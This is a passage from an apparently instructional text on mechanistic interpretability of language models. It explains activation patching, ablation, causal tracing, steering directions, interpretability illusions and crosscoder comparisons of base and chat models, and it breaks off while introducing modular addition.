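A large effect shows that the output is sensitive to the replacement. If the effect remains large with the optimal constant, that is good evidence that the network uses the component's information, though hidden pathways are still possible. Zeroing alone can't establish this, because the component may only supply a steady background signal, as the 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment turned out to do.

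Khemais explains this kind of disagreement with a simplified model in which the contributions of components add up. Ablating a component removes its whole contribution, while copying its activation from one input to another changes the output only by the difference between its contributions on the two. If a component adds 5 to the output on each input, ablating it lowers the output by 5, but copying its activation changes nothing. If it adds 3 on the first input and 0 on the second, ablating it on the second has no effect, but copying in its activation from the first raises the output by 3.

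A large effect from ablating a component does not show what the component does. On the indirect-object task, the logit difference could disappear if we ablate either a head that copies "Mary" to the output or an earlier head that directs the copying head's attention to that name.

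## Contrast: swapping activations between matched inputs

Removing a head from GPT-2 small can show that the model needs the head to answer "Mary". But the head might matter because it tracks names, because it registers that the text is in English, or because later layers depend on its usual output. A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking why the model answered "Mary" rather than something else. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

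Suppose a room has two lamps and only the left one is lit. The electricity supply is one cause of its light, but both lamps have power, so the switches explain why the left lamp is lit rather than the right one. The left lamp was dark last night during a power cut. Its switch was on both nights, so the supply explains why it is lit tonight but was dark last night.

Researchers can compare two runs of a neural network experimentally, by copying activations from one into the other. They choose a clean input that produces the behaviour being studied and a similar, corrupted input that does not. If a component produces the same activation on both inputs, copying it changes nothing.

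### Choosing the corrupted input

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the choice of matched input with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark the same and locates the parts that represent the language. They suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

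In the indirect-object task, small changes to the names can separate properties that are easy to confuse. The clean sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes John, who is second in the list instead of first | Parts that represent the answer's name or its position |
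| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, but it is still first in the list | Parts that represent the answer's name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Anna | No name occurs twice | Parts that depend on the repetition |
| Bob and Anna … Charlie | Every name changes and none occurs twice | Any part that deals with the names |

Suppose a head records only whether the answer is first or second in the list. Patching could find the head with "Mary and John … Mary", but would miss it with "John and Mary … Mary" because the answer's position stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when testing a finished hypothesis.

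### Noising and denoising

Researchers can patch in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, replacing one component's activation with the saved value and letting all later components recompute.
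4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

In noising, the researcher does the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the logit difference falls. This is the same as resampling in ablation studies, except that the researcher chooses the other text instead of drawing it at random. Patching every head of GPT-2 small separately in one direction takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts.

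A common way to report the result of denoising is as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. If the clean value is 3, the corrupted value is −3 and the patched value is 0, the recovery is 0.5.

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. In the small network, only denoising detected h1, and in the "and" version, only noising did. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a head with a backup can behave like h1 in the original network, and a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like h1 in the "and" version, so using only denoising or only noising can miss important components.

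They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron reads both words and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted input is two random words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer, because the model computed the saved activation from both clean words. Denoising the head does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Noising either one breaks the behaviour. A successful denoising experiment may therefore find only the last stage of a mechanism, because that stage's saved activation already includes the results of the earlier stages.

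Patching a whole component A also changes everything that reads from it. If patching A changes the output, A may act through a later component B, or it may write to the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Path patching can distinguish these cases by changing what one component receives from A and leaving A's other connections unchanged.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the disagreement between noising and denoising. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, M(a) the component's activation on a, and Y the output measure, such as the logit difference. Y(a′, M(a)) is the output on the corrupted input with the component's clean activation copied in. The two effects are

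denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Subtracting one from the other gives

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT, the interaction term, measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the small network with y = min(1, h1 + h2), let a be (1,0), a′ be (0,0) and M be h1. The clean output is 1 and the corrupted output is 0. Both patched runs output 1, because h1 or h2 is 1 in each. So INT = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the formula becomes 0 = 1 − 1. In the "and" network, both patched runs output 0, so INT is 1 and the formula becomes 1 = 0 + 1.

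The formula follows from simple algebra, so it holds for any network. It helps interpret the noising effect, which includes the interaction as well as the component's own contribution, though researchers have often treated it as the contribution alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect interactions to be common in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output. They compare this with a medical study in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote a stomach infection in younger adults but prevent it in older ones, so a single number for alcohol's effect would have hidden the role of age.

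To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked the attention heads of several models by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that noising and denoising put the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | Corrupted input | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
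| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | Starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32.

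The rankings agreed best when the two inputs were similar. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the most informative comparison is between the two versions of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Both versions use the same model and task, but using three new names instead of swapped ones lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509.

A simple example shows why the interaction is smaller when the inputs are similar. Suppose the output is m × b, where m is the component's activation and b is the contribution of the rest of the network, and both are 1 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one. Denoising m raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. Noising m lowers the output from 4 to 2, an effect of 2. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 1, which is as large as the denoising effect. If both clean values are 1.1 instead, the effects are 0.1 and 0.11, and the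 interaction is 0.01, a tenth of the denoising effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · C

Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δB is the change in the information that bypasses the component, and C is the greatest curvature (largest second derivative) of the later computation between them. When the inputs are similar, both changes are small, and the bound shrinks with their product. If the later computation adds the two effects, the interaction is zero however different the inputs are. The interaction is usually zero in transformers that researchers compile from known programs. In a direct test on six heads of GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's original activation and the patched one.

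Similar inputs aren't always better, though. After the names are swapped, each sentence still repeats a name, so the comparison can miss attention heads that only detect the repetition.

The effect of noising two components together is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction. For h1 and h2 in the small network, this is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with their averages over corrupted prompts. This lowered the logit difference by 0.374 for the second MLP, 0.517 for the third, and 1.107 for both together, 0.216 more than the sum. A larger group has a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components, so a group of 26 has about 67 million.

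Measuring every interaction is therefore impossible. Ranking components by the denoising effect alone doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a low rank to any component that works only when others are in their clean state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead recommend reporting the interaction as a warning that a component's importance depends on the rest of the network. For a single component, this requires only patching in both directions.

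### When patching and ablation disagree

Ablation can disagree with both forms of patching, because it removes a component's whole contribution instead of swapping it for another. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that neither the ablation effect nor the patching effect limits the size of the other. The proof includes cases where patching any single component reverses the model's decision but ablating any single component does not.

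In the simplest case, the contributions of two components add up to a score, and the model answers "Mary" if the score is positive and "John" if it is negative. On the clean input each component contributes 1, so the score is 2. On the corrupted input each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1. Copying one component's clean value into the corrupted run gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer to "Mary", so a researcher who only patched would call each component decisive. Removing one component from the corrupted run leaves a score of −0.5 and the answer is still "John", so a researcher who only ablated would call each component unnecessary.

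Neither component responds to the other, so there is no self-repair. The interaction term is also zero. Noising one component lowers the clean score by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, and denoising it raises the corrupted score by the same amount. Patching and ablation can therefore disagree even when noising and denoising have equal effects.

The theorem assumes that contributions add up and that the decision depends linearly on the total. Khemais looked for the same disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the output of its first MLP changed the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the relevant directions in that MLP's weights left the network's answers correct on 57% of the affected inputs. The search had found only one component in that network that was sufficient by itself, so redundancy may not explain the disagreement.

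Khemais also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five pairs of indirect-object prompts with different names. For each pair, Khemais used a search to choose six components (attention heads and MLPs) that restored the clean answer when patched together. Recovery was at least 0.96 for four pairs and 0.67 for the fifth. Setting the same six components to zero in the clean run had a different effect from patching them in every pair, with gaps of 0.22 to 0.85 between the two measures.

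This result fits the theorem but is only a weak test of it. The theorem covers single components and doesn't predict the size of the gap, while the experiment changed six components at once. The experiment also used different inputs for patching and ablation, so the inputs may explain part of the gap. The search selected components because patching them worked, which favours patching. Five prompt pairs on one task in one model can't show how common the disagreement is.

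### Choosing a measure

In the two-component example, noising and denoising change the score by the same amount, but a researcher who measured accuracy would see an effect only from denoising, because only denoising changes the answer. When accuracy is the measure, whichever component pushes the model past the threshold appears responsible for the whole effect, even if several others contribute as much.

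Probability has a related problem, because the same contribution can look trivial or decisive depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of the right answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7% but a probability of 30% to 76%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also found that probability can miss components that hurt performance. One likely reason is that the right answer often has a probability close to zero in the corrupted run, so a harmful component can hardly lower it further.

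Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer the logit difference, which usually changes by about the amount a component adds. But a patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that disrupts the model so badly that both names get the same logit raises the difference to 0, for an apparent recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to check each answer's logit separately. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with those in the clean run. It detects changes in either direction, including changes unrelated to the task.

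### Causal tracing

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of denoising called causal tracing to study where language models store facts. They created the corrupted input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens, so they didn't need a second sentence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model's probability for "Seattle" was 0.923 on the original sentence and 0.001 after the noise was added.

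The researcher then restores the original activation at one token and layer, and calculates

tracing effect = P("Seattle") with the activation restored − P("Seattle") without it

Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had an especially large effect on average, and proposed that the model retrieves facts there.

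Zhang and Nanda tested how much this pattern depends on the noise, using 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restoring five MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, there was no prominent peak at that layer. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring several layers together also gave a more pronounced peak than adding up their separate effects, so a sharp peak may partly reflect interactions between neighbouring layers.

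Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, though they don't conclude that the results with noise are illusory. On the indirect-object task, one head normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. When they added noise to the second "John", this attention largely disappeared, and the head appeared to harm performance. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing the tokens gave a sharper pattern than adding noise. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens because the corrupted input is then an ordinary sentence.

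### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also developed an editing method called ROME, which changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP layer. It adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + u·vᵀ

When an input to the matrix has a component along v, the edit adds a multiple of u to the output. If that component is large for Paris and small for other subjects, the edit can make the model give a new answer about Paris without changing most other facts. Meng and colleagues used their average tracing results to choose which layer to edit.

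If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 652 facts it already knew. For each fact, they edited the model at one of several layers to give a chosen false answer and calculated

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) ÷ (1 − P before the edit)

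where P is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits within that range still worked.

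One possible reply is that almost every edit succeeded, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

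A second reply is that tracing tests whether restoring an activation helps a model recover the right answer from a noisy input, while editing with ROME overrides the right answer on a normal input. Hase and colleagues therefore designed an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing effects were related to success on this task, but they explained only a small part of the variance. Always choosing an early-to-middle layer to edit worked better than following the tracing results.

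These findings are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but weaker evidence against its account of where models recall facts. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. In the small network, h1 and h2 carry x1, but changing only the final step could make the output 0 on every input. So a successful edit doesn't confirm where a model stores a fact, since an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well.

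## Contrast: directions and comparisons between models

Patching an activation from one text into another shows what matters for that pair of texts. Researchers can also average over many texts to look for a direction in activation space that correlates with a property in general, then use it to detect the property or push a model towards it. They can also compare two models on the same text.

### The difference-in-means direction

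To find a direction for some property, a researcher runs the model on inputs that have it and on matched inputs that lack it, averages the activations of each group at the same layer, and subtracts:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average with the property and μ⁻ the average without it.

Suppose a model's activation on a film review consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and the second is the review's length in hundreds of words. If the positive reviews average 300 words and the negative ones 100, then

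d = (1, 3) − (0, 1) = (1, 2)

The direction for sentiment is (1, 0), so d mostly measures length. The dot product of d with a positive review of 100 words is 1 + 2 = 3, but with a negative review of 400 words it is 0 + 8 = 8. Collecting more reviews doesn't fix this if the positive ones still tend to be longer, but choosing reviews so that both groups average 200 words does, because then d = (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0).

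Even with matched groups, d can differ from the direction a linear probe learns. Suppose each extra hundred words now adds (1, 1) to the activation, while positive sentiment still adds (1, 0). With matched lengths, d is still (1, 0), but it separates the reviews badly because length also changes the first number. A probe does better with (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero, so length cancels out. But (1, −1) equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation shifts it toward that of a more positive but also shorter review. The best direction for detecting a property may therefore be a poor one for changing it.

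### A direction for truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes a similar argument about truth. Marks and Tegmark ran Llama 2 models on simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and computed the direction between the mean activations for true and false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes probes based on the geometry of the activations, such as this difference-in-means method, from probes that maximise the probability of the correct labels.

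True statements tend to be more predictable, which is an obvious confound. For the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability the largest model gave the text. For negated city statements the correlation was −0.63, since the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some probes on statements together with their negations. They also trained control probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The control probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less predictable, so predictability alone can't explain how well the truth probes generalised.

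They then tried to change the model's answers. They gave it Spanish words with English translations, added or subtracted the direction at a few positions, and measured the shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model treats a false statement as it normally treats a true one, or the reverse. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

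| Training text | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

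The difference in means had a much larger effect than the probe, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But the direction from the control dataset, which contains no factual statements, changed the model's answers from false to true almost as well as the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and predictability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. With a correlation that high, the test can't show which of the two a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

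### What successful steering shows

Marks and Tegmark's intervention is an example of steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·d

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. If adding a sentiment direction makes a model write cheerful reviews, later layers evidently respond to that direction, but the model may not use it when it writes cheerful reviews on its own.

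Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes the gap easy to see. It turns an input x into three hidden units and an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2·h2 + h3

The network's output always equals x, which it carries through h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0. Adding α to h3 raises the output by α, but adding α to h2 raises it by 2α. So h2 is the better steering direction, even though the network never uses it.

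To show that a model uses a direction, researchers must first check that ordinary inputs move the activation along it, which rules out h2. They must then check that movements of the usual size affect the output, by copying in values from other inputs or by removing the component along the direction. A large α can't show this, because it may move the activation further than ordinary text ever does. Finally, they must rule out properties correlated with the one they are studying, as with truth and predictability.

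Failure to steer is also hard to interpret, since adding a direction too strongly can disrupt the model before the intended effect appears. A model may even respond to the intervention itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added directions for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With their main prompt, it sometimes answered yes when they had added a direction and never when they hadn't.

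The model reported some concepts much more often than others, so Macar and colleagues computed the difference in means between the two groups of concept directions. For the often-reported concepts, they replaced the part of each direction along this difference with the corresponding part from a rarely reported concept, and detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that part and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. The part along the difference in means therefore affected detection, but the rest of the direction had about as much effect.

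### Features that detect and features that steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on how well their directions detect a concept and how well they steer a model towards it. The tests used two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of four layers. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. For steering, the models followed ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards the concept. A language model then gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

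| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Using labelled texts to choose sparse autoencoder features greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. The word-count classifier detected the concepts almost as well as the probe without using anything from inside the model, so high detection scores on these texts are weak evidence about the model's internals.

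*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that autoencoders did badly at steering because researchers chose features by the texts that activate them. Arad and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens each feature's direction most promotes, then calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much the model's probability for the listed tokens rises when the feature is strongly amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

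One feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about hair. Features with high scores on both were rare. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third.

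Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score to 0.546 at one layer of the larger Gemma model and 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare it with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the scores by about 86% and 21%. Prompting scored over 1.07 at both layers.

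Later work supports the view that the choice of features matters. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the features above a minimum output score and chose a separate strength for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights, but still not as well as prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

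A high output score still doesn't show that a model normally uses the feature in this way. Arad and colleagues calculated the score by raising the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation on the prompt. In the three-unit network, h2 would pass a similar test.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching avoids arbitrary strengths because it copies values from real inputs. To patch only one direction v, of length 1, a researcher moves the activation a to the position along v that the other input's activation a* occupies:

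patched a = a + (v·a* − v·a)·v

Even this can make an unused direction look important, as Makelov and colleagues show with the same three-unit network. Let v be (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h1 and h2. Patching along v from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and raises the output from 1 to 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had changed to 5. Yet the output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is normally 0. Along v, the two inputs differ only because of h1, and the patch adds half of the difference in h1 to h2, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the patch succeeds by activating a dormant pathway.

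Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal. Wang and colleagues reported that an MLP between them contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it.

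The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions and patched along the remainder, the reduction in logit difference fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, reversing the model's preference, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal. They consider that direction faithful, partly because of further tests of how the later heads use it.

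Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal test rejects even h3, which carries the signal. Patching h3 from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5, but keeping only the part of h3's direction that affects the output gives 1.8. However, their calculation also shortens the direction, and restoring its length to 1 brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the illusory direction, because only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects the output and the removal turns both directions into that one. In this small network, then, the test can't distinguish h3 from the illusory direction.

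Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. This seems the better reading, because accuracy doesn't measure contributions too small to change the answer on their own.

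The deeper disagreement is over whether to call such directions an "illusion". Wu and colleagues think they simply reflect how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden units of the small network can swap the roles of the good and bad directions. In GPT-2, though, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

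The direction v can also be described as half of a pair whose effects normally cancel. Patching v and the perpendicular directions (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h3 separately from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the small network's output by 4, −4 and 4, respectively. Patching the whole activation changes it by 4, the sum of the three. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up in this way in any network, at least approximately when the change is small. To that approximation, one part can have a larger effect than the whole activation only when the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

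DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On film reviews in a small Qwen model, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz brought the effect close to that of the whole activation by changing only the training target, and they conclude that most of the excess came from the objective. Makelov and colleagues' good direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream (123.6%). A learned direction with a larger effect is therefore not necessarily closer to what the network does. Researchers should report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside that of the direction.

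### Comparing two models

Researchers can also compare two models by running the same text through both. Usually one is a fine-tuned version of the other, meaning developers trained it further, for example to answer questions as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning generally takes far less computation than the original training, so the changes may be easier to understand than the whole model.

The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract one's activations from the other's at the same token and layer, then average the differences over many texts. This makes most sense when the models share a starting point, because otherwise the same position in activation space could mean different things in each. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in these differences. Such traces are evidence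 of what the training changed, but the fine-tuned model's behaviour may also depend on much that didn't change.

A crosscoder breaks the comparison into features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one list of features for both models, with a separate direction in each:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ·bⱼ

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ·cⱼ

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, which is the same for both models, and bⱼ and cⱼ are the feature's directions. Each sum also has a constant term. If bⱼ has length zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model. Researchers had taken this as a sign that fine-tuning introduced the concept.

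Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which this inference fails. Both come from the standard sparsity penalty, which is proportional to

Σ fⱼ·(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose its true strength is 0.3 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and its activation is fixed at 1. With a penalty weight of 0.6, training lowers each estimated strength by 0.3, to zero in the base model and 1.7 in the chat model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, and its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

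In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. If each model's direction has length 1, a shared feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features that are always active together add 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, which also makes 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and a single concept that exists in both models can look like one that the chat model lost in fine-tuning and another that it gained.

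To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took the direction of each supposedly new feature, found the scaling factor that best fitted it to each model's activations, and divided the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They made the same calculation separately on the reconstruction error, to detect shrinkage, and on the reconstruction, to detect decoupling.

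They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder classed 3,176 features as present only in the chat model, but most of them showed one or both errors. A different design, BatchTopK, allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text. It doesn't penalise the length of the directions, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two of those places instead of one. Its chat-only features showed almost no sign of either error. Some responded to false information, personal questions or different reasons for refusing a request. The chat-only features also helped account for the difference between the two models' predictions.

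### Isolating what the training changed

Even when a feature is new, fine-tuning changes several things at once, including the data and the objective. Macar and colleagues separated some of these when they investigated how models come to report injected concepts. They compared public versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1 from successive stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it reported injections more often when there was none than when there was one. The rate of correct reports minus the rate of false ones was −11.5 percentage points. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, raised this difference to 9.8 points.

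That comparison alone couldn't show whether the data or the objective was responsible. Macar and colleagues therefore trained new copies of the earlier version on the same 5,000 pairs of answers. DPO gave a difference of 14.4 points, while imitating only the preferred answers gave −13.5. Removing any one subject from the data didn't eliminate the effect, and training on any one subject produced some of it. This is good evidence that the effect came from learning the contrast between better and worse answers.

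Training comparisons like this explain why one version of a model can do something another can't, but the ability also depends on components both versions share. The same applies to the features Minder and colleagues found. A refusal feature may be new in the chat model, while the parts that identify what a request is about were already in the base model. If those parts do the same thing in both models, they cancel out when a researcher subtracts one model from the other, even if they are essential to the refusal.

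## Reverse engineering: recovering the algorithm

Reverse engineers want to recover a network's whole computation, including the parts that cancel out in a comparison between two models. They aim for a description precise enough to predict both the network's outputs and the effects of untested changes to parts of the network. The formula for the small two-input network met this standard because it gave the output even for hidden values that no input produces.

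*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) follows the steps that Sharkey and colleagues describe, except that it treats what each component does separately from how the components interact. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) adds that when a check fails, researchers revise the components or their hypotheses and start again.

### Addition on a circle

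The standard example is a small transformer that does modular addition: it adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this with p = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

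Nanda and colleagues claim that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. It turns an input n into cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p), the coordinates of a point that travels round the circle k times as n goes from 0 to p. The network does this for several values of k, called frequencies. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

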